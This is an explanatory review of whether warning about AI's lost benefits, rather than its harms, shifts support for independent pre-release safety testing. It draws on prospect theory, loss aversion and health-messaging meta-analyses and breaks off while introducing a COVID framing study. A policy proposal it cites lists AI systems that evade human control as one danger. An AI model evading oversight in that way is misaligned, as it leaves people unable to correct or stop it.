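# Does framing AI risk around lost benefits change how the public and policymakers respond?

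## Three ways to talk about lost benefits

Framing means choosing what to stress in a message and how to word it. People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe can stress the deaths and damage, or the cures, wealth and future that people would never get. Stressing one over the other may win more support for precaution, meaning measures that limit or slow a technology before anyone has proven harm. It may also change nothing, or put people off. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied similar choices in messages about health, climate and food. Few have tested this one on AI, so much of the evidence comes from other subjects and may not carry over.

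### Four messages about one rule

One proposed rule would require the most capable AI systems to pass independent safety tests before release. Politicians are already arguing over versions of it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that US Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked Congress a few days earlier for independent assessment and for evaluation gates before deployment.

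Here are four short messages that a voter or a senator might read about the rule.

| Type | Sample message | Position on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm warning | An AI system that no outsider has tested could slip out of control and kill millions of people. Require independent tests before release. | For |
| Lost-benefits warning | AI could bring cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. If an untested system causes a catastrophe, we will never get them. Require independent tests before release. | For |
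| Gain-worded message | AI could bring cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. Independent tests help us keep that future. Require them before release. | For |
| Delay-cost argument | AI could bring cures for cancer and Alzheimer's. Every month of testing is another month in which patients die waiting. Do not require tests before release. | Against |

A harm warning stresses the death, damage or suffering that an AI catastrophe would cause. A lost-benefits warning stresses the good things people would never get if such a catastrophe happened. Gain wording states the advantages of following a recommendation, in this case testing. A delay-cost argument holds that precaution itself delays or forfeits AI's benefits. The last three all open with the same sentence about cures, but the delay-cost argument then opposes the rule.

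Real examples are less tidy, and the harm warning is the easiest to find. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a proposal called the *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. It cites cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and systems that evade human control. It calls for independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys such systems, which is nearly the sample rule, and for an outright ban on the most dangerous ones. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gave a much starker warning in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

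The closest match for the lost-benefits warning is a remark by Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford. Sample (2026), in *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, reported Wooldridge's fear that the rush to market could end in a disaster that shatters confidence in AI, as the burning of the Hindenburg in 1937 shattered confidence in passenger airships. Wooldridge complained that commercial incentives were coming ahead of caution and safety testing. He warned of losing public confidence, which is a step short of losing the cures in the sample message, but the reasoning is the same in both cases, that carelessness now could deprive us of the technology.

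The gain wording comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and that the government be able to block a release. Most of the argument rests on risk, but the last line promises that the faster such policies arrive, "the sooner we can all share in AI's incredible benefits".

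### How the delay-cost argument works

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts numbers to the argument that delaying AI means losing its benefits. He responds to the well-known warning *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent many of those deaths.

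Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

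(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. The 1,400 does nearly all the work. Suppose a successful launch added only 20 years, for a total of 60. The same sum would then tolerate a risk of no more than one in three.

A testing rule, however, delays a launch rather than forbidding it. In Bostrom's later models, the danger falls as safety research advances, and for many settings the best policy is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. A round of safety tests could fit inside that pause. The daily death toll also overstates the harm a testing rule would do. If a regulator holds back one model for three months, the lives lost are those that this model would have saved in that time, surely far fewer than 170,000 a day.

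Other writers make the argument more bluntly. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) describes a pause as a case of "lost futures". The post argues that AI progress depends on a momentum of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into a long AI winter. Sorting messages by vocabulary would group this post with the lost-benefits warning, even though the two make opposite recommendations.

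Supporters of precaution mostly accept that delay means losing some benefits. Amodei grants that regulation can directly reduce a technology's benefits. *The standard case for delaying AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the losses as postponed medical breakthroughs and shorter lives for people alive today. The dispute is over how large these losses are and whether AI's benefits depend on the dangerous systems. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. KatjaGrace also thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for very long, and compares those who fear a permanent stop to a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, a plea to the people who build frontier AI, agrees that AI will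 save lives but says that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, can do so without superintelligence.

Ralston's reply matters for anyone who wants to use a lost-benefits warning, which works only if its audience believes that AI will bring great benefits and that a catastrophe would destroy them. The delay-cost argument also depends on the first belief, and adds that the benefits will come late if the most capable systems do. A campaigner can therefore praise AI's promise and still dispute the claim about delay, but the audience may remember only the praise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens with the hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The essay goes on to call for slower progress, but an opponent of the testing rule could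 use the same opening.

### Rewording the facts and changing the subject

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of framing. In equivalence framing, two messages state the same facts in different words. To use invented figures, "testing raises the chance that we get the cures from 80% to 90%" is equivalent to "testing cuts the chance that we miss the cures from 20% to 10%." Anyone who accepts one must accept the other, so any difference in how people respond comes from the wording. In emphasis framing, the messages focus on different facts, such as jobs in one and national security in the other.

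Replacing a harm warning with a lost-benefits warning is usually emphasis framing. The sample warnings make different claims, one that millions could die and the other about cancer and Alzheimer's, and a reader may believe either claim while doubting the other. If the lost-benefits warning did better in an experiment, the experiment alone would not show whether the reason was hope, news about medicine, relief at a calmer tone, or greater trust in a speaker who seems to like technology.

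The choice between a harm warning and a lost-benefits warning differs from the choice between gain and loss wording, which most health research has studied. Loss wording states the disadvantages of not following a recommendation. By that definition both warnings use loss wording, since each describes what may happen if nobody tests the systems. The harm content could also be put in gain wording: "Independent tests help keep millions of people safe." A trial that compares gain with loss wording therefore doesn't test the difference between a harm warning and a lost-benefits warning. Its results bear most directly on the choice between the lost-benefits warning and the gain-worded message about the same benefit. Even there the match is imperfect, because "with tests we keep the cures" and "without tests we may lose them" are separate claims, and a careful reader could accept only one.

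Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A message about losing a cure that nobody has yet may not trigger it, because the cure may not feel like something to lose.

### How an experiment measures a message

Suppose a researcher recruits 4,000 adults and a computer randomly assigns them to four groups of 1,000. One group reads the harm warning, one the lost-benefits warning and one the gain-worded message, while the control group reads nothing about AI. Everyone then says how strongly they support the testing rule. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should be much alike in age, politics and earlier worry about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the messages are the likely cause. If people chose what to read instead, those who picked lost cures might already differ from those who picked extinction. The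 control group is needed because the effect of a week of alarming news could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of a message.

Comparing the lost-benefits group with the control group shows whether the lost-benefits warning has any effect. To learn whether it works better than the harm warning, the researcher has to compare the two warning groups directly, and many persuasion studies don't include that comparison.

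Researchers report the size of an effect in several units. The simplest is the percentage point. If 50% of the control group and 58% of the message group support the rule, the effect is 8 points. For answers on a scale, such as 1 to 7, researchers often use the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the averages are 4.8 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, d is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention. The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things are related, here which message people read and how they answered. When the groups are the same size and the effect is small, r is about half of d.

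If support in the control group is 50% and opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2, an r of 0.1 and a shift of 8 percentage points are roughly the same effect. With an effect of this size, someone picked at random from the message group would be more supportive than someone picked at random from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Differences between two messages are often small, and detecting small differences requires very large samples. With 1,000 people per group and support near 50%, a gap of 4 points can easily arise by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points requires nearly 10,000 people per group. A small study that finds no difference between two framings therefore shows only that any difference is probably not large.

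Whether a study measures attitudes, intentions or behaviour matters as much as the size of its sample. An attitude is a view, such as favouring the testing rule. An intention is a plan, such as meaning to write to a senator about it, and behaviour is an action, such as writing the letter. A message can change attitudes without changing behaviour, since agreeing with a sentence on a screen takes little effort. Policymakers, too, can tell an interviewer that they favour testing and then vote against the bill.

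### What would count as success

For a campaigner, a lost-benefits warning succeeds if it raises support for precaution. Making people more worried about AI or more excited about cures is not enough, and excitement about cures could lower support for the testing rule. To justify replacing the harm warning, the lost-benefits warning would also have to raise support more than the harm warning does.

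A message about lost benefits should not cause backlash, which here means moving people away from the position the message recommends. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blames a backlash on the sensational voices of 2023 and 2024, which Amodei says used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without enough evidence to justify them. That may be right, but there was no control group, and commercial interests or a change of government could have produced the same political turn. An experiment would show backlash if people who read the message supported the recommended rule less than people who did not. Researchers also have to look for backlash within groups, because a message that wins over Democrats and repels Republicans can leave average support unchanged.

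Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. A reader could accept Irving's 50%, feel frightened, and conclude that a testing rule is pointless. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and wants to give people "something inspiring to fight for". An experiment can check whether talk of lost cures does that better than talk of death by measuring perceived efficacy, meaning whether people believe that the tests would work and that the government could carry them out.

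Finally, the effect has to last. Most experiments question people minutes after they finish reading, but a bill can take years to pass, and in that time voters and senators will also hear from the other side. If a lost-benefits warning gains 4 points at first but loses them as soon as its readers encounter the delay-cost argument, it has done little for the testing rule.

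## What theories of choice predict

People's aversion to loss gives campaigners less reason to warn about lost benefits when the benefit is a cure that nobody has yet. Such warnings rely on the idea that people hate losing things and will therefore respond to being told what they stand to lose.

### Prospect theory and the disease problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, whereas economists had usually assumed that people compare final states of wealth. A value function then assigns a subjective value to each gain or loss.

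Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* describes a value function that gets flatter as the amounts grow, so the difference between losing $100 and losing $200 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,100 and losing $1,200. The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is how the theory represents loss aversion. In one sample of undergraduates, most refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

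Because the curve flattens, saving 600 lives does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so people tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. The curve also flattens for losses, with the opposite effect. Losing 600 lives does not feel one and a half times as bad as losing 400, so a gamble that might avoid any deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths.

Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of framing in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), using a problem that psychologists still use. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programmes. One group of 152 people read that the cautious programme would save 200 people, while the gamble offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the cautious programme. Another 155 people read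 that 400 people would die under the cautious programme, while the gamble offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same, but only 22% of the second group chose the cautious one.

The finding has held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) put the problems from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and got matching results on 94% of them, though the effects were somewhat weaker. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested many versions of the disease problem on 1,697 US adults. With the usual wording, people took the gamble 24% of the time when the options described gains and 48% when they described losses. When both options stated the gains and the losses (for instance, 200 people saved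 and 400 not saved), the gap shrank from 24 points to about 10. Voters who have heard both sides of the argument about AI are probably closer to the second situation.

These theories may not apply directly to warnings. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, Kühberger (2023) puts the effect in disease-type problems at a d of about 0.6, which is large for this field, but points out that prospect theory explains framing only where the options differ in risk. People in the disease problem chose between a certainty and a gamble, both described in the same terms. A campaign message instead recommends one option and gives reasons for it. For such messages, Kühberger found only weak evidence that gain or loss wording makes any difference.

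### What a missing cure is worth

Prospect theory still offers a way to compare a benefit that people have with one that they only hope for. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the value function. They paid 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and certain sums of money, and the typical student's choices fitted these formulas:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

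v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

A benefit of 100 units has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5, when framed as a gain and −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129.5, when framed as a loss.

If people take life today as their reference point, a cure would be a gain worth 57.5. If the cure never comes, they stay at zero and miss out on that 57.5. This is a forgone gain, a benefit that a person never had and does not receive. If the cure already exists and people think of it as part of their lives, taking it away would be a loss of 129.5, more than twice as much.

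The credit card industry once made use of this difference. Kahneman and Tversky cite the economist Richard Thaler's observation that its lobbyists wanted shops to call the gap between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Card users pay the same either way, but most people mind forgoing a discount less than paying a surcharge. A warning about losing cures that do not exist yet is like the discount, because it concerns a gain people would forgo. A harm warning concerns lives and health, which its readers already have, so prospect theory predicts a stronger response to it, other things being equal.

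The lost-benefits warning could catch up if people come to think of the cures as already theirs. Kahneman and Tversky allowed that expectations help to set the reference point, and Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) provide good recent evidence in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. They measured the loss aversion of 500 people and then offered them a dull transcription job. There was a 50% chance that they would earn 20 cents a task. Otherwise their pay would not depend on their work, and would most likely be nothing in one version of the job and $20 in the other. If only the present state of affairs mattered, people would have agreed to the same amount of work in both. Instead, the more loss averse people were, the more their willingness to work tended to rise when they had good reason to expect the $20, as if earning less would be a loss. In a second experiment,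 1,024 people decided whether to exchange goods, and expectations again mattered more to the loss averse. Expectations did not explain everything that people did in either experiment.

This suggests that a lost-benefits warning gets stronger as its readers grow more confident that the benefits will arrive. In a simple version, someone who gives the cure a 50% chance of arriving feels its absence half as a loss and half as a forgone gain. The disutility of missing it is then (57.5 + 129.5) / 2, or 93.5. For someone who gives it a 20% chance, the disutility is about 72. A campaigner would therefore have to convince people that the cures are coming before warning that we might lose them.

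People's circumstances probably matter too. In *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, Mellers and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine earning a certain salary and to rate how they would feel, from −5 to 5, if it changed by $10,000. At a salary of $60,000, a cut lowered ratings by about 3.9 points, while a rise lifted them by only 1.6. At $20,000 the pattern reversed, with a cut lowering ratings by about 1.5 points and a rise lifting them by about 4.5. Someone dying of an incurable disease is more like the person on $20,000, and a cure may mean a great deal to them even when it is presented as a gain. But when Mellers and colleagues asked other people directly whether the cut or the rise would stir stronger emotions, most chose the cut at both salaries. Dying patients also have the most to lose from delay, so a message that affects them could lead them to oppose the testing rule.

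### Why losses can lead people to gamble

Even if people count AI's benefits as theirs, they may not want precaution. Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when they see outcomes as losses, and a delay for testing can look like a certain loss.

The prediction depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is, because in prospect theory they also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a 5% chance of a loss counts as about 11%, and a 50% chance counts as about 45%.

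Suppose an untested system has a 5% chance of destroying benefits worth 100, and that testing would remove the danger but sacrifice 5 of those benefits for certain. The average loss is 5 either way. The certain loss of 5 has a value of about −9.3, while the gamble has a value of 0.11 × −129.5, or about −14.4, so people should choose testing. Now raise the danger to 50% and the loss from testing to 50. The certain loss has a value of about −70 and the gamble about −59, so people should choose the untested system. The students in the 1992 study showed a similar pattern. They typically treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equal to a certain loss of $8, more than the average loss of $5, and a 50% chance as equal to a certain loss of $42, less than the average loss of $50.

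Hardly anyone thinks that a few months of tests would mean losing half of AI's benefits. The gamble would appeal mainly to people who share the expectation in the LessWrong post about lost futures that a short delay will become a very long one. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day could have a similar effect. If the reference point is a world in which nobody dies of disease or ageing, waiting means certain losses, and launching superintelligence is a gamble that might end them.

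It is unclear how far these calculations apply to a real catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman limited the prediction about unlikely losses to outcomes that are not extreme, and the loss of civilisation is extreme. Kühberger also reports that an earlier pooled analysis of disease-type experiments did not find the reversal of the usual framing effect that the theory predicts at low probabilities.

How people describe the delay caused by testing may also matter. Kahneman and Tversky report an experiment in which 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a certain loss of $50. When the $50 was presented as the price of insurance against the same risk, only 35% refused to pay it. A supporter of the testing rule might therefore do better to present the delay as an insurance premium, while an opponent would want people to see it as a loss.

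### How general is loss aversion?

Psychologists and economists disagree about how many people are loss averse, though the usual answer is most. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh 1.96 times as much as gains on average, somewhat below the 1992 estimate of 2.25.

In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) found much less loss aversion among the general public than among students. They offered people a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which a loss-averse person should refuse. Among students, 28% accepted, compared with 60% of a representative sample of 1,000 US adults. Economists asked to predict the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept. Just 10% of these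 economists said they would take the bet themselves, which may help to explain their mistake. Using a longer series of choices, Chapman and colleagues classed about half of US adults as loss tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than gains.

David Gal, a professor of marketing, goes further in the Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*. Gal argues that people have no general bias towards avoiding losses, and that messages worded as losses persuade no better than messages worded as gains. Gal accepts that large losses often matter more than large gains, but for ordinary reasons. For example, someone who loses $10,000 might lose their home, while gaining $10,000 might pay for an extra holiday.

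Calling loss aversion a fallacy seems too strong, since losses weigh about twice as much as gains on average across 150 articles. However, much of that evidence comes from students, and Chapman and colleagues point out that some earlier studies never offered a losing bet, so they could not have detected people who would accept one. The survey of US adults is a better guide for a campaign aimed at the general public. It suggests that about half the audience would not weigh losing a cure more heavily than gaining one, even if the campaign presented the cure as something they already had.

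Gal's point about ordinary reasons also applies to experiments on AI. If a warning about harm has a stronger effect than one about lost benefits, loss aversion may play no part in the difference, because dying is worse than missing out on a cure for a disease one may never get.

The other numbers in the theory are uncertain too. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates and found a flatter curve than the one from 1992, with exponents near 0.7 instead of 0.88. They could not explain most of the large differences between studies. With the newer averages, an owned benefit still counts for a little over twice as much as a forgone one. An exponent near 0.7 also means that a benefit ten times as large feels only about five times as good, so a warning that lists ten cures may gain little from the last few.

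### Benefits that people forget to count

A lost-benefits warning might work for the simpler reason that people had not thought about the benefits until somebody mentioned them. An opportunity cost is the benefit a person gives up by choosing one option over another. Opportunity cost neglect is the tendency to ignore that benefit unless something brings it to mind.

Shane Frederick and colleagues (2009) gave people a choice between buying a DVD for $14.99 and not buying it. For some, the option not to buy included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases. People presumably knew this already, but the reminder cut the share who would buy from 75% to 55%. In another of their studies, it cut the share from 73% to 37%.

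Later experiments found much smaller effects. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 experiments on shopping, donations, health policy, criminal sentencing and other choices, and found an average effect of d = 0.22. A reminder with that effect would lower the share of people choosing an option from 50% to roughly 40%. The original experiments had unusually large effects, and without them the average fell to 0.16, or about 7 percentage points, but remained statistically significant. Tests on the full set suggested that unfavourable results were missing, but tests without the original experiments did not. A few studies found the opposite effect, including one in which older people became more willing to spend after the reminder.

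An effect of that size would be useful to a campaign if it carried over to AI risk. A voter who hears that an AI company wants to release a model quickly may think about the product and not about the decades of medical progress that a disaster could prevent. A lost-benefits warning would remind them of that loss, and a specific warning would probably work better. Maguire and colleagues found a weaker effect in one study of choices between smaller payments soon and larger payments later, where the reminder said only that people would get nothing at a certain date and didn't suggest anything they could have done with the money. This single study differed from the others in several ways, but it gives a reason to prefer "we will never get a cure for Alzheimer's" to "we will miss out on AI's benefits".

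However, the argument that testing rules delay AI's benefits fits these experiments better than the lost-benefits warning does. When people consider a testing rule, the rule is the option in front of them, like the DVD, and choosing it means giving up earlier access to AI's benefits. An opponent who points this out gives much the same reminder as Frederick and colleagues did. The lost-benefits warning is about a disaster that might happen if the rule fails to pass, which is a risk and only loosely an opportunity cost. Opportunity cost neglect therefore suggests that reminding people of forgotten benefits will influence them, but perhaps more when the reminder comes from the rule's opponents.

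### When good news lowers perceived risk

Praise for a technology can also make it seem safer. In reality, risks and benefits often go together, since people would not put up with something that was both dangerous and useless. But the more beneficial a technology or activity seems, the safer people tend to think it is. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) found that this pattern was linked to whether people felt favourably or unfavourably about the thing overall. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it.

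A correlation like this might have other explanations, so Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) ran experiments. In one, people answered under time pressure, which leaves less room for careful analysis, and the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. In another, people read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although they had learned nothing new about it. Those who read that the risk was high likewise tended to lower their estimate of the benefits.

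This is a problem for a lost-benefits warning, because talk of cures could make a catastrophe seem less likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers value AI's benefits at 100 and put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the expected loss is 10. A passage about cures raises the value to 130 but also makes AI feel safer, so the perceived chance drops to 7% and the expected loss falls to 9.1. The readers now think more is at stake but have slightly less reason to want the tests.

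A harm warning may have the opposite side effect. If it makes people doubt AI's benefits, it also makes delay seem like less of a loss, which weakens the argument against delay without answering it. This could help those who give the warning in a debate where both sides speak. It could also give people who care about the benefits a reason to dislike harm warnings, since a public that stops believing AI will produce cures may not mind losing them permanently.

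Finucane and colleagues did not test texts that, like a lost-benefits warning, praise a technology and warn of disaster in the next sentence. The warning might cancel the warm feeling created by the praise, or readers might remember only one of the two. The affect heuristic also does not predict how fear affects people, which may depend on whether they think the tests would work.

### Predictions that experiments can test

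These ideas disagree about what should happen when people read the warnings about the testing rule.

| Idea | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Loss aversion, measured from life today | The harm warning raises support more than the lost-benefits warning, because people already have their lives and do not yet have the cures. |
| Loss aversion, measured from what people expect | The lost-benefits warning works best on people who already expect AI to bring cures, and gains strength if they first read evidence that the cures are close. |
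| Risk-taking over losses | Talk of losses lowers support for tests among people who see delay as a large and certain loss, especially if they think a catastrophe is likely. |
| Opportunity cost neglect | The lost-benefits warning raises support compared with no message, and naming a particular cure helps. The delay-cost argument lowers support at least as much. |
| Affect heuristic | The lost-benefits warning makes AI seem safer than the harm warning does, and may raise support less or even lower it. |

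An experiment that measures only support for the rule could easily miss the effects of a lost-benefits warning. The warning might remind people of the stakes and also make AI feel safer, and these two effects could cancel out, leaving support unchanged. To detect them, researchers would need to ask people beforehand whether they expect AI to bring cures, and afterwards how great they think the benefits are and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

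## Pooled trials of gain and loss wording in health and vaccination

Health researchers have compared gain wording with loss wording since the 1980s, and on average the choice has made very little difference. They typically give everyone the same advice, such as to wear sunscreen, but tell some people about the healthy skin they will keep if they follow it and others about the cancer they risk if they don't. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the choice between the gain-worded message about cures and the lost-benefits warning.

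### The old advice about prevention and detection

For a long time, the usual advice was to promote prevention with gain wording and detection with loss wording. A leaflet about flossing would describe healthy teeth, while a leaflet about breast screening would describe the danger of missing a tumour. The psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey set out the reasoning in 1997, drawing on prospect theory, which predicts that people avoid risks when they think about gains and take them when they think about losses. Flossing is safe, so gain wording should encourage it. A mammogram can feel like a gamble because it may reveal cancer, so loss wording should make people more willing to have one.

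Early experiments seemed to support this idea. Covey's *The Role of Dispositional Factors in Moderating Message Framing Effects* cites a 1987 study in which loss wording worked better for getting women to check for breast cancer, and a 1993 study in which gain wording worked better for promoting sunscreen. The idea became what van 't Riet, Cox and colleagues call an "influential notion" in *Does perceived risk influence the effects of message framing?*

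The advice to use gain wording for prevention and loss wording for detection applies the theory loosely, since a leaflet about sunscreen doesn't offer a choice between a certainty and a gamble. The advice is also hard to apply to AI. A testing rule is meant to prevent a disaster, but the tests would work by detecting dangerous systems, so either wording could fit. And someone who supports the rule isn't risking bad news about their own body, as someone who goes for a medical screening is.

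### Averages close to zero

In 2007 the communication researchers O'Keefe and Jensen published a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 93 studies of disease prevention, covering 21,656 people. Gain wording was more persuasive, as the old advice predicted, but only by r = .03. If half an audience already agrees with a message, an effect that size would raise the share by about 2 percentage points. Even this small advantage seemed to come from studies of dental hygiene. For safer sex, skin cancer prevention and diet, they found no significant difference.

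O'Keefe and Jensen later did the same for detection. Covey describes the advantages they found for either wording as very small and inconsistent across studies.

Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, suspected that these averages combined different kinds of outcome, so they analysed behaviour separately from attitudes and intentions. They collected 189 results from 94 studies. Gain wording changed prevention behaviour more than loss wording did (r = .083, or roughly 7 percentage points), most clearly for skin cancer prevention, quitting smoking and exercise. Wording made no difference to attitudes, intentions or detection behaviour.

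It is odd that wording would change what people do without changing what they plan to do. Perhaps the trials that followed people's behaviour used longer messages or recruited more motivated people. The effect may also fade. It was r = .15 for behaviour measured straight after the message and r = .077 at a later follow-up, although the difference was not significant on the more cautious of two statistical tests. The result about attitudes matters most for the AI testing rule, because supporting a law is an attitude. Gain wording might have a small advantage in getting people to write to a senator, since that is a behaviour.

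Vaccination is a closer parallel, since it is a precaution that many people distrust. O'Keefe and Nan (2012), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination*, pooled 32 comparisons covering 11,814 people and found no significant difference between the wordings. Neither the vaccine being promoted nor the phrasing of the outcomes changed this result. They found a hint that parents deciding for their children respond more to loss wording, an exception that *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, still mentions.

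A trial in India gives some reason to doubt it. *Behavioral interventions for vaccination uptake* describes how health workers or other visitors spoke to mothers face to face about the tetanus vaccine. They told some mothers that a vaccinated child is more likely to be healthy, and others that an unvaccinated child is more likely to get tetanus and suffer. Full immunisation was 1.7 times as likely in the two message groups combined as in a control group, and the researchers detected no difference between the two messages. This is only one trial, but it measured vaccinations instead of intentions, and everyone in it was a parent.

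*Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reached a similar result for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The review covered 19 studies and found no clear effect of framing on attitudes or intentions. Loss wording had a weak advantage, but the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion, and too few studies had measured whether people got vaccinated.

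### Do the averages hide differences between people?

An average effect of zero could mean that wording never matters, or that gain wording works 8 points better than loss wording on half the audience and 8 points worse on the other half. In the second case, a campaigner who could tell the two halves apart could persuade more people by choosing the wording that works better for each.

Replying to O'Keefe and Jensen in *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior*, Latimer, Salovey and Rothman (2007) accepted the numbers but argued that what matters is how each person sees the behaviour, not how researchers classify it. *What difference does a frame make?* uses smoking as an example. Quitting prevents disease, so the old advice would call for gain wording, but a smoker who dreads withdrawal may see quitting as risky and respond better to loss wording.

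Some evidence suggests that the better wording depends on the audience and on what they are told. In one laboratory experiment, people read about a vaccine against West Nile virus that worked either 9 times out of 10 or 6 times out of 10. Wording made no difference on average, but gain wording did better for the more reliable vaccine and loss wording did better for the less reliable one. In a trial that combined messages with a drug to help people stop smoking, women who saw little risk in quitting stayed off cigarettes longer when their materials used gain wording. In three studies of flossing, people who mainly seek good outcomes flossed more after reading gain wording, while those who mainly try to avoid bad outcomes flossed more after reading loss wording.

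Covey later reviewed 50 experiments to see how often such differences appear. Together, the experiments tested 23 traits and beliefs that might change how people respond. The average difference between gain and loss wording was statistically significant in 16 of 81 tests, and a difference that depended on the reader was significant in 47 of 100. Chance alone would produce about 5 significant results in 100 tests, so people probably vary in their responses. The true rate may be lower than 47%, since Covey left out unpublished manuscripts, and researchers who test many traits tend to write up the ones that gave significant results.

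The results were fairly consistent for temperament but much weaker for perceived risk, which was central to the reply's case. Ten experiments looked at how risky people thought the behaviour was, or at the related question of whether their peers were doing it. Four found that gain wording did better when the risk seemed low, but only one of those also found that loss wording did better when the risk seemed high. The other six found either no such pattern or one that contradicted the prediction.

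*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), a larger and more discouraging review, drew on 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The better option typically had an advantage of about r = 0.10. The prediction intervals, which estimate where the next study's result is likely to fall, ran from below zero to above it, so the option that works better on average could easily be the worse one for a particular campaign. This remained true when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked only at studies that met several conditions at once, where one would expect the benefit of a matched message to appear.

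The reply seems right that people differ, but researchers still can't predict those differences well enough for a campaigner to rely on them. Latimer and colleagues didn't promise large effects. They pointed to VERB, a multimillion-dollar American media campaign that encouraged children aged 9 to 13 to exercise. After two years its effects ranged from r = .06 to .12, which were among the largest recorded for such a campaign. Rewording a single paragraph about AI testing is unlikely to have a larger effect. Matching the wording to the audience would also be difficult in practice, because a campaign can tailor emails to different readers but everyone who watches a televised speech hears the same words.

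### An experiment in 84 countries

Most of the trials in these reviews were small, and many took place in rich Western countries. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, by Dorison and more than 500 co-authors, reports an experiment that helps address both problems. It ran between April and September 2020 in 48 languages, with 15,929 people in 84 countries.

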